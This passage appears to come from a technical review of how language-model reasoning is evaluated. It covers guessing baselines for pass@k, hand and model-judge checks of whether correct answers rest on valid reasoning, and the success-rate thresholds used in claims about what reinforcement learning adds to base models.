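A score of 1 means the model solved everything, and 0 means it did only as well as the list. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a coverage of 97% at k = 1,000, so its normalized coverage was (0.97 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73), or about 0.89. All eight Pythia models had negative scores, meaning they did worse than the list, although their ordinary coverage curves rose steadily.

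The formula for normalized coverage breaks down as the baseline approaches 100%. With random integers as the baseline, the 7-billion-parameter checkpoint's normalized coverage on AIME 2024 is 0.53 for a single sample and about −241 for 8,192. The second figure has almost nothing to do with the model's ability, because the random baseline leaves so little room for improvement that two missed problems produce an enormous negative number.

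Yona and colleagues also tested a mixture, which takes a few answers from the model and fills the remaining tries from the list. With 10 answers from Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 990 from the list, coverage at k = 1,000 was 91%, compared with 97% for 1,000 answers from the model alone and 73% for the list alone. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the figures were 87%, 94% and 73%.

Yona and colleagues suggest from this that models either know an answer or can't do much better than informed guessing. That claim is a little too strong for the results. The mixture closes three quarters of the gap between the list and the larger Llama model, and two thirds of the gap for the smaller one. The paper's figure of about 93% for both models is higher because it divides the mixture's coverage by the model's total coverage, including the part that the list could reach alone. The difference between 97% and 91% is about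 eight problems out of 128, and the larger model may be able to solve some of these properly, but only rarely.

The mixture also doesn't show how the model found its other correct answers. Even if a model reasons its way to the answer 12 on its 300th attempt, guessing from the list will solve the same problem within the first ten guesses. The baseline shows how much of the coverage guessing could explain. Determining how much actually came from guessing requires other evidence.

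The models did worse against guessing on Entity Questions, a set of simple factual questions about people, places and works. Here the list contained the most common training answers to the same kind of question, so the guesses for a player's position included "midfielder". At large k, the list beat all four models tested, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the mixture beat both the list and the models. The number of different answers explains much of this. The training data contain only 52 different answers to questions about playing positions, but 9,608 to questions about someone's child. For Gemini Flash, the list did better on the kinds of question with the fewest different answers, and the model did better on those with the most.

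### Pythia on mathematics and on programming

Brown and colleagues found that Pythia-160M, a model with only 160 million parameters, solved 0.27% of 128 MATH problems with one sample and 57% with 10,000. Guessing from the list of common answers solved 73% of the same problems with only 1,000 tries, so the model's improvement doesn't by itself show that repeated sampling uncovered a hidden ability.

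On CodeContests, by contrast, every Pythia model had zero coverage with the same number of samples. A correct answer there is a program that passes hidden tests, and no short list of common programs would pass them. This result is what we would expect if Pythia's success on MATH came mostly from guessing common numbers.

The contrast doesn't prove that explanation, because the two tests also differ in subject. Brown and colleagues suspect that the zeros come from a shortage of code in Pythia's training data, which would produce them even if Pythia's mathematics were sound. A cleaner test would keep the subject the same and change only the form of the answer. Brown and colleagues could have used MiniF2F-MATH, a set of 130 MATH problems that require a formal proof in the proof-checking language Lean, but they ran two Llama models on it and no Pythia model. If they had tested Pythia, a failure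 could still have meant that it didn't know Lean.

Evidence from MATH itself supports the guessing explanation more directly. Yona and colleagues read ten of Pythia-12B's correct answers and found that the reasoning was wrong in nine.

### Choosing a baseline

A guesser that makes independent tries needs only one ingredient, a rule for how often it gives each answer. Let g(a) be the probability that it gives the answer a. Its coverage is then the average, over all problems, of

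1 − (1 − g(a))^k

where a is the right answer to each problem. The baselines differ in where g comes from.

**Uniform guessing** gives every possible answer the same probability. It requires no data, but someone has to decide which answers are possible. AIME's rules settle this. For a question whose answer could be any number, raising the limit from 1,000 to one million makes a correct guess 1,000 times less likely. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026), which tests models on problems where the obvious answer fails, defines chance as the number of acceptable answers divided by the number of all answers within a size limit that it reports. It also notes that a guesser who ignores the problem's constraints could still beat this figure by favoring some answers over others.

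**Common answers** give a stronger baseline when earlier questions of the same kind are available, though the gain can be small for questions with a single answer. In *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026), uniform guessing scores 25.0% on 3,842 questions, and always choosing the option that was most often correct in training scores 28.1%. Common answers can also help on the Vietnamese school exams in *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026), where some questions have four true-or-false statements each and true and false answers are not equally common. Giving the same four answers to every such question beat independent guessing on 18 of the exams.

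A guesser may not need training data to exploit common answers. Yona and colleagues also tried guessing 1, 2, 3 and so on for every MATH problem, which did about as well as TrainCounts up to roughly 100 guesses. After that, TrainCounts did better because it began to include common fractions and negative numbers. Knowing that competition answers tend to be small whole numbers therefore gives a guesser most of the advantage at k = 100.

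The most informative baseline for testing whether a model's answers depend on the question is the same model's answers to a different question. A researcher checks the model's answers to problem B against the correct answer to problem A, then averages over many such pairs. This requires no new samples and preserves the model's habits, including its tendency to give certain numbers more often than others.

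Suppose a model ignores every AIME problem and ends with a random integer from 1 to 20. On a problem whose answer is 7, it will be right at least once in 50 samples about 92% of the time. Uniform guessing over 1,000 integers would succeed only about 5% of the time, so the model would seem to have a real ability. But if the model were given a different problem and still graded against 7, it would again succeed about 92% of the time, which would show that its success didn't depend on the problem.

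*Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) applied this kind of shuffling to a method that accepts a model's answer when a separate check gives a matching one. On the main problem set, the method accepted answers to about 76% of the problems, but only about 1% after the check's results were randomly re-paired with other problems. On multiple-choice questions, acceptance fell from 41% to 23%, so more than half of the original rate could have come from letters that matched by chance. The medical paper includes a similar control that pairs each question with another question's options, where a model that reads the question should do no better than chance. These 2026 papers apply their controls to single answers or to an acceptance rule, but the same shuffling works for pass@k.

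If problem A asks for a country and problem B asks for a year, the answers to B will never match the answer to A, and the baseline will be too easy to beat. Shuffling among questions of the same type avoids this. Yona and colleagues did something similar by counting answers separately for each kind of factual question.

Researchers can also withhold the evidence instead of changing the question. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tests how well models answer questions about collections of documents. Without the documents, six leading models answered an average of 11.2% of the questions correctly. They got more than half of the yes/no and two-option questions right, which suggests that they knew some of the answers from training. Researchers can use this baseline to measure how much the documents help, but not to measure luck, because it counts remembered facts together with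 lucky guesses.

For some questions, none of these methods works. Yona and colleagues give the example "Which land mammal has the longest tail?" The answer, giraffe, is not common in the training data, so TrainCounts would miss it, but a person listing land mammals would soon reach it.

### Whether a list is a fair rival

TrainCounts never repeats a guess, but a model's samples are drawn independently, so 1,000 of them usually contain far fewer than 1,000 different answers. Someone could object that the list wins only because it doesn't waste tries on repeats. Yona and colleagues acknowledge this difference and add that sampling methods designed for more varied answers might beat the list by a wider margin.

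Avoiding repeats helps little when k is small compared with the number of possible answers. With 1,000 equally likely answers, 128 guesses succeed 12.8% of the time without repeats and 12.0% with them. With 1,000 guesses, the figures are 100% and 63%. Repeats also matter when some answers are more common than others. If an answer makes up 1% of the training answers, it must be among the 100 most common, so a list ordered from most to least common will include it in the first 100 guesses. Drawing 100 times at random from the training answers would find it only 63% of the time.

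Whether this is unfair depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone deciding whether to pay for 1,000 samples should compare them with the best cheap alternative, which need not repeat answers. But to test whether the samples reflect the question, the baseline should repeat answers about as often as the model does. Drawing training answers at random, with repeats allowed, is closer to this. The wrong-question baseline is better still, because its answers, including the repeats, come from the model. Another option is to limit the list to as many guesses as the model gave different answers. If a model's 1,000 samples on a problem contain 60 different answers, the list would get 60 guesses.

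The objection does affect how to read Pythia's negative scores on MATH. They show that a fixed list would have been more useful than Pythia's samples, but a model whose answers depended on the question could also do worse than the list if it repeated itself too often. The objection doesn't apply to the AIME calculation, because the random integers there are drawn independently and can repeat.

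## Checking whether right answers came from valid reasoning

A lucky-correct answer is a right final answer reached by invalid reasoning. To find out how much of a model's coverage came from such answers, someone has to read its chains of thought, the reasoning it writes before each final answer.

### A right answer from wrong reasoning

Yona and colleagues give an example from Pythia-12B. Josh and Mike live 13 miles apart and cycle toward each other. When they meet, Josh has ridden for twice as long as Mike, at four-fifths of Mike's speed. How far has Mike ridden? If Mike rode x miles, Josh rode 2 × 4/5 = 1.6 times as far, so 2.6x = 13 and x = 5.

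Pythia also answered 5. Its chain starts by giving Josh 2 · 5 = 10 miles, with no explanation of the 5. It then gives Mike's distance as both x miles and 4x miles. From 10 = 4x, the chain ends with x = 5, although that equation gives x = 2.5. The 13-mile distance and the ratio of the speeds never appear.

People who say that a base model "would eventually produce" a solution usually mean that it could already reason its way there. A right answer alone doesn't show this, because the reasoning behind it may be invalid. If a model answers a problem correctly with probability p, and a share v of those right answers (the validity rate) comes with valid reasoning, then it produces a valid solution with probability p × v. For example, if 1% of samples are right and a tenth of those have valid reasoning, the rate of valid solutions is 0.1%. With 128 samples, the model has a 72% chance of at least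 one right answer but only a 12% chance of at least one valid solution.

### What people found when they read the chains

Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model, had reached the listed answer to a GSM8K problem. Of these, 96 were valid, six were invalid, and three matched a listed answer that was wrong. They read three chains per problem and grouped the problems by success rate. In the hardest group, which the model solved in at most 10% of samples, 11 of the 15 chains were valid, one was invalid, and three were the ones that matched the wrong answer.

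Yona and colleagues found that nine out of ten chains from Pythia-12B were invalid, which points the other way, but the sample is small. The exact 95% interval for the invalid share is about 56% to nearly 100%. Their standard was also strict. One problem asks for √27 rounded up minus √26 rounded down. Pythia replaced √26 with √27 and got 1, which is right because both roots round down to 5. The chain contains no false statement, but it gives no reason for the swap. In another case the printed final answer is 1729 and the correct answer is 14, so that chain shouldn't have been in the sample. Most of the others are as confused as the bicycle example.

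Yue and colleagues took the problems that a model solved in more than 0% but less than 5% of its samples, read every chain of thought that reached the right answer, and counted the problems with at least one valid chain. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that seemed easy to guess. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer each problem many times without reasoning and dropped those it occasionally got right, which left 18 of the 30.

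| Hand check | Model | Problems | What the figure counts | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | chains | 96 of 105 |
| Yona and colleagues | Pythia-12B | MATH | chains | 1 of 10 |
| Yue and colleagues | base model | hard GSM8K | problems with a valid chain | 24 of 25 |
| Yue and colleagues | RLVR-trained | hard GSM8K | problems with a valid chain | 23 of 25 |
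| Yue and colleagues | base model | hard AIME 2024 | problems with a valid chain | 5 of 6 |
| Yue and colleagues | RLVR-trained | hard AIME 2024 | problems with a valid chain | 4 of 6 |

The base model's AIME figure leaves out a seventh problem, where skipped steps made the chain hard to judge.

Most problems can have at least one valid chain even if the validity rate, the share of right answers reached by valid reasoning, is low. On GSM8K, Yue and colleagues drew 128 samples per problem, so a problem with accuracy below 5% had at most six right answers. If every problem had six, a validity rate of 42% would give about 24 out of 25 problems a valid chain. On AIME 2024, with 1,024 samples, a problem below 5% could have up to 51 right answers, and a validity rate of 3.5% would be enough for five out of six problems. These are extreme cases, because problems with fewer right answers need a higher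 validity rate. The GSM8K result is still good evidence that the base model often reasoned correctly. The AIME result shows that valid chains exist, but is little evidence of how common they are.

Whether a chain counts as valid also depends on how strict the check is. One chain that Yue and colleagues print as correct uses the right method to count the residents of a town who own all four kinds of object. It adds the totals to 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, giving the right answer, 73. A reader checking whether the model knew the method would probably accept this chain, even though it fails a line-by-line check.

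### Why the hand checks do not conflict

The validity rate depends on how good a model is at the problem. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, separate two probabilities: α, the chance that a valid chain ends in the right answer, and β, the chance that an invalid one does. If a model writes a valid chain with probability r, Bayes' rule gives

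v = rα / [rα + (1 − r)β]

Suppose valid reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time (α = 0.9) and invalid reasoning reaches it 1% of the time (β = 0.01). If the model reasons validly in half its samples, 99% of its right answers come from valid reasoning. If it does so once in 1,000 samples, only 8% do, even though β is the same. Llama-3-8B-Instruct on grade-school problems is close to the first case, and Pythia-12B on competition problems is close to the second.

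A low success rate doesn't always mean that few of the right answers come from valid reasoning, as Brown and colleagues' hardest group shows. If accidental hits are rarer than valid solutions, most right answers will be valid. But β tends to be high on benchmarks with short numerical answers, and these benchmarks supply much of the evidence about base models.

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined how often the same model reached right answers through flawed reasoning on benchmarks of different difficulty. Human graders marked the reasoning as flawed if it skipped essential steps, contained a logical or calculation error, or misunderstood a concept, though they could ignore minor slips that didn't affect the result. For Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, the share of right answers with flawed reasoning was higher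 on harder benchmarks. Model size mattered less than specialization. On AIME, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model had a lower share than the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors.

Wang and colleagues also found more flawed reasoning chains when they credited any right answer among many samples than when a reward model picked one sample. By contrast, *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports that most right answers in a random sample inspected by hand had valid reasoning, especially at larger k. Wang and colleagues' finding is easier to explain, since a larger k mainly adds problems the model rarely gets right. Bayes' rule predicts that right answers to those problems are less likely to have valid reasoning, unless accidental right answers are rarer still.

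### Counting only valid chains

Wen and colleagues built the hand check into the metric. CoT-Pass@k uses the pass@k estimator of Chen and colleagues but replaces c, the number of right answers among n samples, with d, the number that also have valid reasoning:

CoT-Pass@k = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

If 2 of 10 samples have right answers, ordinary pass@3 is 0.53. If only one of those answers has valid reasoning, CoT-Pass@3 is 1 − 84/120, or 0.30.

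Reading every chain by hand would take far too long, so Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, to judge the chains. They collected three verdicts on each chain and reported results under three rules, which accept a chain if at least one, a majority or all of its verdicts are positive.

On ordinary pass@k, Qwen2.5-32B caught up with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the RLVR model trained from it, as k grew. Yue and colleagues had found the same pattern. On CoT-Pass@k, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which was held after the base model's training data ended, so the base model couldn't have memorized those answers.

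One of the base model's lucky correct answers was 480, on a problem about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The model wrongly assumed that every such rhombus is a square, then placed the crossing point of the diagonals on the curve instead of at the origin.

There was no clear gap at large k on MATH-500 or AMC23, another set of contest problems, because the base model could already produce chains that the judge accepted. Wen and colleagues attribute the trained model's lack of improvement on Minerva to that benchmark's physics questions and free-form answers. They also compared Skywork-OR1-Math-7B with its starting checkpoint, a distilled reasoning model, and found no distinct gap in CoT-Pass@k at large k, even on AIME. The evidence for an extended reasoning boundary in mathematics therefore comes from one pair of models on two contests with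 30 problems each.

Flawed chains also survived training. Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training and found that after 400 steps, the median validity rate was only about 0.7 on problems the model had learned to answer correctly almost every time. As long as α is greater than β, valid chains earn above-average rewards and become more common. But once every answer in a group is right, all the rewards are equal, so training can no longer favor valid chains over the flawed ones that remain.

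### How a judge's errors build up

At k = n, CoT-Pass@k counts a problem as solved if the judge approves a single chain with the right answer. "At least one valid chain" is therefore a best-of-many criterion, just like pass@k. Suppose the judge wrongly approves an invalid chain with probability f. If a model has L lucky-correct answers to a problem and no valid ones, the chance of at least one false approval is

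1 − (1 − f)^L

| Lucky-correct answers | f = 1% | f = 5% | f = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 97% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | nearly 100% |

A judge that wrongly approves one bad chain in 20 will probably approve at least one of 20 lucky answers, and so certify the problem. This assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If all 20 chains make the same mistake, the judge may approve or reject them together, and the chance of certifying the problem stays closer to 5%.

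The value of f depends on the voting rule. If the three verdicts were independent and each had a 5% chance of approving a bad chain, the chain would pass the "any" rule 14% of the time, the majority rule 0.7% and the "all" rule about 0.01%. Over 20 lucky chains, the chance of at least one false approval would be 95%, 14% and 0.2%, respectively. But the verdicts come from the same model reading the same text, so if it misses an error once, it will often miss it again.

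These errors can favor the trained model. On a hard problem, a base model might have five lucky answers, while the trained model has 500 right answers that all rest on the same kind of flawed shortcut. The judge then has 100 times as many chances to approve a bad chain from the trained model. Wen and colleagues checked by hand some problems that had a few right answers but no approved chain. This can reveal valid chains that the judge rejected, but not flawed chains that it approved. They also repeated the AIME comparison with two larger judges, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and got the same trends with slightly lower scores. This is reassuring only if the judges don't all miss the same kinds of errors.

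### Testing the judge

In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) measured what the judges respond to. They took 720 correct solutions from two Qwen3.5 models and made four damaged copies of each. The first copy had a wrong number in the middle of the chain, and the second lacked the last quarter of the reasoning, but both kept the right final answer. In the third, only the final answer was wrong. In the fourth, the wrong answer replaced the right one throughout the chain. Three judges each gave three verdicts on every version. Wen and colleagues used one of these judges, R1-distill. The figures show acceptance under the majority rule.

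| Version | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| Wrong number in the chain | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter missing | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Wrong final answer only | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

No judge flagged the wrong number. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 rejected most solutions whose final answer disagreed with the chain, but rejected fewer when the wrong answer appeared throughout, even though that chain has more errors. Their verdicts seem to depend more on whether the chain and answer agree than on whether the mathematics is correct. CoT-Pass@k never sends wrong answers to the judge, so the last two rows don't directly measure its error rate, but they show that R1-distill is a poor checker.

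These results don't mean that f is 92% for lucky-correct answers, because a sound derivation with one altered digit is much closer to a valid solution than the rhombus chain, and Taşaltı and colleagues did not check whether each altered number affected later steps. They describe a 2026 study that comes closer to the question, in which Sun and colleagues constructed solutions with right answers and invalid reasoning. Leading models accepted up to half of these solutions as flawless. At f = 50%, five lucky answers are almost certain to produce at least one false approval.

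The judges do respond to some feature of real chains from older models. Qwen3.6 approved 62% of the right answers from Qwen2.5 models, the family that Wen and colleagues studied, and 95% of those from newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. With 64 samples, coverage exceeded CoT-Pass@64 by 19.7 percentage points for the older models and by only 4.1 for the newer ones. The gap was smaller for the newer models partly because they usually had dozens of right answers to each problem they solved, and only one had to be approved. But the difference between the generations remained when Taşaltı and colleagues compared problems with equal numbers of right answers.

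Some of the remaining difference comes from the length limit on the judge's output. A judge that runs out of tokens gives no verdict, so it can't approve the chain. For one judge, Gemma 4, such cases could account for up to 93% of the difference measured on Qwen3.5 models in their long-reasoning mode.

### Validity rates and blind review

A researcher can estimate a per-sample validity rate by drawing a random sample of right answers and reporting the share with valid reasoning. More samples make this estimate more precise but don't push it toward 100%, whereas the chance of finding at least one valid chain of reasoning rises with the number of samples.

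This share still needs a correction for the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge approves a valid chain with probability s and an invalid one with probability f. If it approves a share a of all the chains, the validity rate is

v = (a − f) / (s − f)

With s = 90% and a = 60%, the validity rate is 65% if f is 5%, but only 25% if f is 50%. If s and f are equal, the formula fails because the judge's verdicts carry no information about validity. The two were nearly equal for the altered numbers, where R1-distill approved 90% of the undamaged chains and 92% of the damaged ones.

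To estimate s and f, people have to label some real chains by hand. Their labels will be more reliable if they don't know which model wrote each chain, since someone who expects the trained model to reason better may excuse its mistakes. The set should mix chains from both models and include some with wrong final answers, so that labelers can't assume a chain ends in the right answer. The labelers should also agree beforehand on how to treat skipped steps and errors that cancel out.

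*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) used part of this procedure. When a rule-based grader and the language model GPT-5.5 disagreed about a response, one of the paper's authors decided the case without seeing either verdict. In nine of these cases, the response had no answer in the required box. GPT-5.5 was wrong in eight of the nine, each time because it gave credit to a response that stopped before reaching a final answer.

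Small samples limit what hand checks can show. If 5 of 50 chains are valid, the estimated validity rate is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 22%. If a base model gets the right answer to a problem three times in 1,024 samples, there are only three chains to read, so a useful estimate has to combine several problems of similar difficulty. Yue and colleagues read every right-answer chain for their hardest problems, so they could have reported validity rates as well as the number of problems with at least one valid chain.

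Even a valid chain doesn't prove that the model used it to reach the answer, because a model that remembers an answer can still write a sound derivation of it. According to Taşaltı and colleagues, a 2026 study by Yu and colleagues found that RLVR raises accuracy without reliably making the final answer depend on the written chain. This matters less for the claim that a base model can produce valid reasoning, because a valid chain it writes without help is an example of such reasoning.

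### Unit tests and proof checkers

In programming, a lucky guess will rarely pass a good set of tests, but the tests can be faulty. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, had test suites that gave inconsistent results on the same solution. Some solutions relied on the order of items in a Python set, which has no fixed order, so they passed on some runs and failed on others. If a faulty solution passes one run in ten, the chance that at least one of 50 such solutions passes is 99%.

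Tests can also reject good solutions. For 35 of the 122 CodeContests problems that Brown and colleagues checked, some solutions listed as correct failed the tests, often because the tests accepted only one of several valid outputs. These errors make a model's measured success rate too low. At large k, passing wrong programs is the bigger problem. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Stroebl and colleagues in which imperfect tests let through a growing share of wrong programs as the number of samples increased, so true accuracy fell.

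Proof checkers are much stricter because they verify every step. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a model concluded that something was "controlled" because it was operational and had dispensers, but left out the rule connecting those facts to the conclusion. The language-model judges accepted the step, presumably because they filled in the missing rule themselves, but the formal verifier rejected it.

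If a program such as Lean accepts a proof, the proof is valid however many failed attempts came before it. But a mathematics problem written in ordinary language must first be translated into a formal language, which Wang and colleagues describe as a significant challenge. The remaining risk is that the translation leaves out a condition or adds an assumption, so the program correctly accepts a proof of a different and perhaps much easier theorem. A person therefore still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem, but only once per problem instead of once per sample.

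## Choosing the rate that counts as present

Even a proof that a proof checker accepts may turn up only once in 10,000 samples from a model. To say that the model "can" prove the theorem, someone has to choose a threshold, the lowest success rate at which a behavior counts as present.

Philosophers face the same problem when deciding whether a person has an ability. In 1975, Anthony Kenny described a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in his life and can't repeat it because he lacks the ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) explains that this example counts against the principle that anyone who does something is able to do it. A single failure doesn't show that someone lacks an ability either, since a good golfer who misses an easy putt still has the ability to sink it. One hit or miss is weak evidence about ability, so the evidence has to be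 a rate of success.

In a simplified version of the philosopher Romy Jaster's view, people have an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the word "ability" for agents, and people disagree about whether a language model is one. But the definition is easy to adapt by replacing the situations in which a person tries with samples under a stated prompt. It doesn't set a threshold, and the right one depends on why someone is asking. Four are useful for claims about base models: above guessing, high enough for the experiment to detect, high enough for the behavior to occur during reinforcement learning, and high enough to rely on in use.

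### A rate above guessing

Let g be the success rate of a method that ignores the question. The threshold is then

p > g

A model that passes gives answers that depend on the problem, which a high success rate alone doesn't establish. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to do so in what the philosopher Alfred Mele calls the simple sense, but she had no control over the result. She succeeds one time in six, far more often than many base models solve a hard contest problem, but she would roll just as many sixes if asked for a five.

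On AIME, the guessing rate g is 0.001 for a random integer. If a model's true rate is 0.002, it takes many samples to show that the model does better than guessing. With 8,192 samples, it would need 14 correct answers to beat random integers at the 5% level, and it would get that many only about three times in four. For a program that has to pass thorough hidden tests, g is practically zero, so a few successes are enough to show that the model's rate is above g.

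A model can pass this threshold without being able to solve the problem. Suppose it works out only that the answer must be a multiple of 5, then picks one of the 200 candidates at random. It will be right 0.5% of the time, five times the guessing rate. It has made some progress on the problem, but most people who say a base model "can solve" a contest problem mean more than this.

### A rate the experiment could detect

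Wu and colleagues tie their cutoff, ε, to the number of samples. If k samples contain no success, and the researcher accepts a chance ζ of missing a behavior that is really there, then

ε = −ln(ζ) / k

For ζ = 5%, the cutoff is the 3/k bound for a run of k samples without hits, or 3.66 × 10^-4 with 8,192 samples. A model that had the behavior at this rate or higher would probably have produced it at least once in an experiment of this size.

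They then compare each RLVR model with its starting checkpoint and sort the problems by which of the two solved them.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, first version | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B, second version | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
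| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B, mathematics only | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
| Kangheng-OVR-7B, mathematics with images | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

The second version of ProRL still solved 93% of the problems its starting checkpoint had solved, and only 2% of the problems it solved were new.

These counts treat a problem as solved if at least one sample is correct, which can easily happen at rates below the cutoff ε. At a third of ε, 8,192 samples will include a success 63% of the time. If two identical models had that rate on a problem, exactly one would solve it in nearly half of comparisons. Some gains and losses would therefore appear even if training had changed nothing.

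Chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so the imbalance between them is better evidence than either count alone. A split as uneven as 48 gains to 175 losses would practically never happen by chance. One as uneven as Phi-4's 16 to 23 would happen about a third of the time, and one as uneven as OLMo's 83 to 104 about one time in seven. Losses exceed gains in every row, but the evidence for a real net loss is weak for Phi-4, OLMo and the vision model.

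The table also mixes several cutoffs. Wu and colleagues drew 8,192 samples per mathematics problem for the ProRL and 7-billion-parameter text models, but 2,048 for most of their other problems, which raises ε to about 0.15%. For the 14-billion-parameter models, they drew 4,096 and 1,024. They drew only 256 from OLMo, which raises ε to about 1.2%. An improvement from 0.1% to 2% would usually count as a gain with 256 samples, but not with 8,192, because the larger sample would probably have included the behavior before training too. This may be one reason why the OLMo row has the most gains.

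A detectable rate can also be lower than the guessing rate. On AIME, a random integer is correct at a rate of 10^-3, nearly three times the ε of 3.66 × 10^-4. By this standard, every AIME problem is within reach of a program that prints random integers. Wu and colleagues illustrate the base model's broader coverage with AIME 2024, where ProRL's starting checkpoint solved 93.3% of the problems with 8,192 samples and ProRL solved 83.3%. With the same number of samples, random integers would solve nearly 100%. This undermines the AIME example but not the whole table, since AIME supplies only 60 of the 1,547 mathematics problems in their text-only comparisons.

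On AIME, ε exceeds the guessing rate only if the researcher draws fewer than about 3,000 samples. Even then, a single lucky answer would count as a success, so the researcher has to apply the guessing threshold separately.

### When training lifts a rate past the cutoff

If the second theorem by Wu and colleagues were right, RLVR could not raise the probability of a correct output from below ε to above it. But the proof relies on a loose bound and assumes that an output with probability at or below ε never appears among the rewarded rollouts.

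A rate too low to detect reliably is still above zero. An output with a probability of 3.66 × 10^-4 appears in about 0.3% of groups of eight rollouts. If training samples 100 such groups from the same prompt and the probability stays the same, the output has a 25% chance of appearing at least once and earning a reward.

The proof is also about individual token sequences, whereas the measurements use Wu and colleagues' definition of empirical support, which treats all solutions with the same verified answer as one. Any particular long solution is extremely improbable. ProRL's answers to the mathematics benchmarks averaged 6,479 tokens, with an average entropy of 0.52 per token, which puts the probability of a typical complete answer below 10^-1,000. Almost no long token sequence has a probability above ε before or after training, so the theorem rules out almost nothing. The same model can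 still reach the right answer in most of its samples, because it can write a solution in an enormous number of ways.

The graph-coloring puzzles in Reasoning Gym, which require coloring the points of a network so that connected points differ, are a clear counterexample to the theorem's conclusion when it is applied to answers. With one sample, ProRL's starting checkpoint solved 14% of the standard puzzles, 10% of those with 15 points and almost none of those with 20, while the trained model solved 100%, 100% and 88%. After 4,096 samples, the starting checkpoint still hadn't solved about a tenth of the 20-point puzzles, so its rate on those was probably below 0.07%. The trained model solved every one within eight samples.

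Training on smaller puzzles could explain this, because a method rewarded there may also work on larger ones. The proof leaves out this route. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model may know the individual steps but rarely get them all right in one answer. For example, if a puzzle takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it solves the puzzle about 0.1% of the time. Raising each step to 90% raises the success rate to about 35%, even though no step is new.

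They also suggest that training makes answers fit the required format more reliably. They had already adjusted their prompts and answer extraction to reduce formatting failures, but some may remain. On Boxnet, whose answers are structured lists, the starting checkpoint solved 34.5% of the puzzles with 16,384 samples and ProRL solved 49.2%. Better planning and better formatting could both contribute to that gap.

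### A rate that reinforcement learning will encounter

An evaluation can draw thousands of samples from one problem, but RLVR usually draws only a few each time it visits a prompt. Suppose training draws G rollouts per visit and makes V visits. If the success rate stays at p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^(GV)

For a 95% chance that training has at least one correct example to reward, p has to be about 3/(GV) or higher when GV is large. This is the detectability formula with the number of training rollouts, GV, in place of the number of evaluation samples.

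Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, works through the case of eight rollouts. At p = 0.002, a group has no success 98.4% of the time. GRPO then gets no direct signal from the prompt. Repeated visits improve the odds:

| Visits to the prompt | Rollouts | Chance of at least one success at p = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 80 | 14.8% |
| 44 | 352 | 50.6% |
| 100 | 800 | 79.8% |
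| 188 | 1,504 | 95.1% |

When a success finally appears, GRPO gives it a large advantage. In a group with one correct rollout and seven wrong ones, the correct one gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong one gets about −0.38.

Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B for 1,000 updates, with 256 prompts per update. If the training set had 2,000 problems, each would come up about 128 times. A problem with a constant success rate of 0.002 would then produce at least one success 87% of the time. A training run can therefore find the behavior even if 98.4% of groups contain no success.

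The rate may not stay constant, though, because updates on other prompts change the same parameters and can make a rare solution rarer before training samples it. Suppose the rate starts at 0.002 and halves every 20 visits. The chance that a success ever appears is then just over a third, however long training continues. Zhou proposes this kind of loss as the reason RLVR can lower coverage at large k. When every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO gets no signal from that group, so it neither reinforces the wrong answers nor protects the right one.

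To test this, Zhou sorts prompts by the base model's success rate. A prompt is "solved-easy" if the rate is above 60% and "reachable" if it is between 10% and 60%. Below 10%, it is "boundary" if the chance of at least one success in 256 samples is above 40%, and "out of reach" otherwise. The cutoff between the last two classes is a success rate of about 0.199%. A prompt with a rate of 0.2% has a 40.1% chance of a success in 256 samples, so it is barely a boundary case.

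The label also depends on chance, because Zhou estimates each prompt's rate from only 256 base-model samples, kept separate from the samples used to measure coverage. A prompt with a true rate of 0.2% has no success in 256 samples about 60% of the time, which would make it look out of reach. A single success gives an estimated rate of 0.39% and puts the same prompt in the boundary class.

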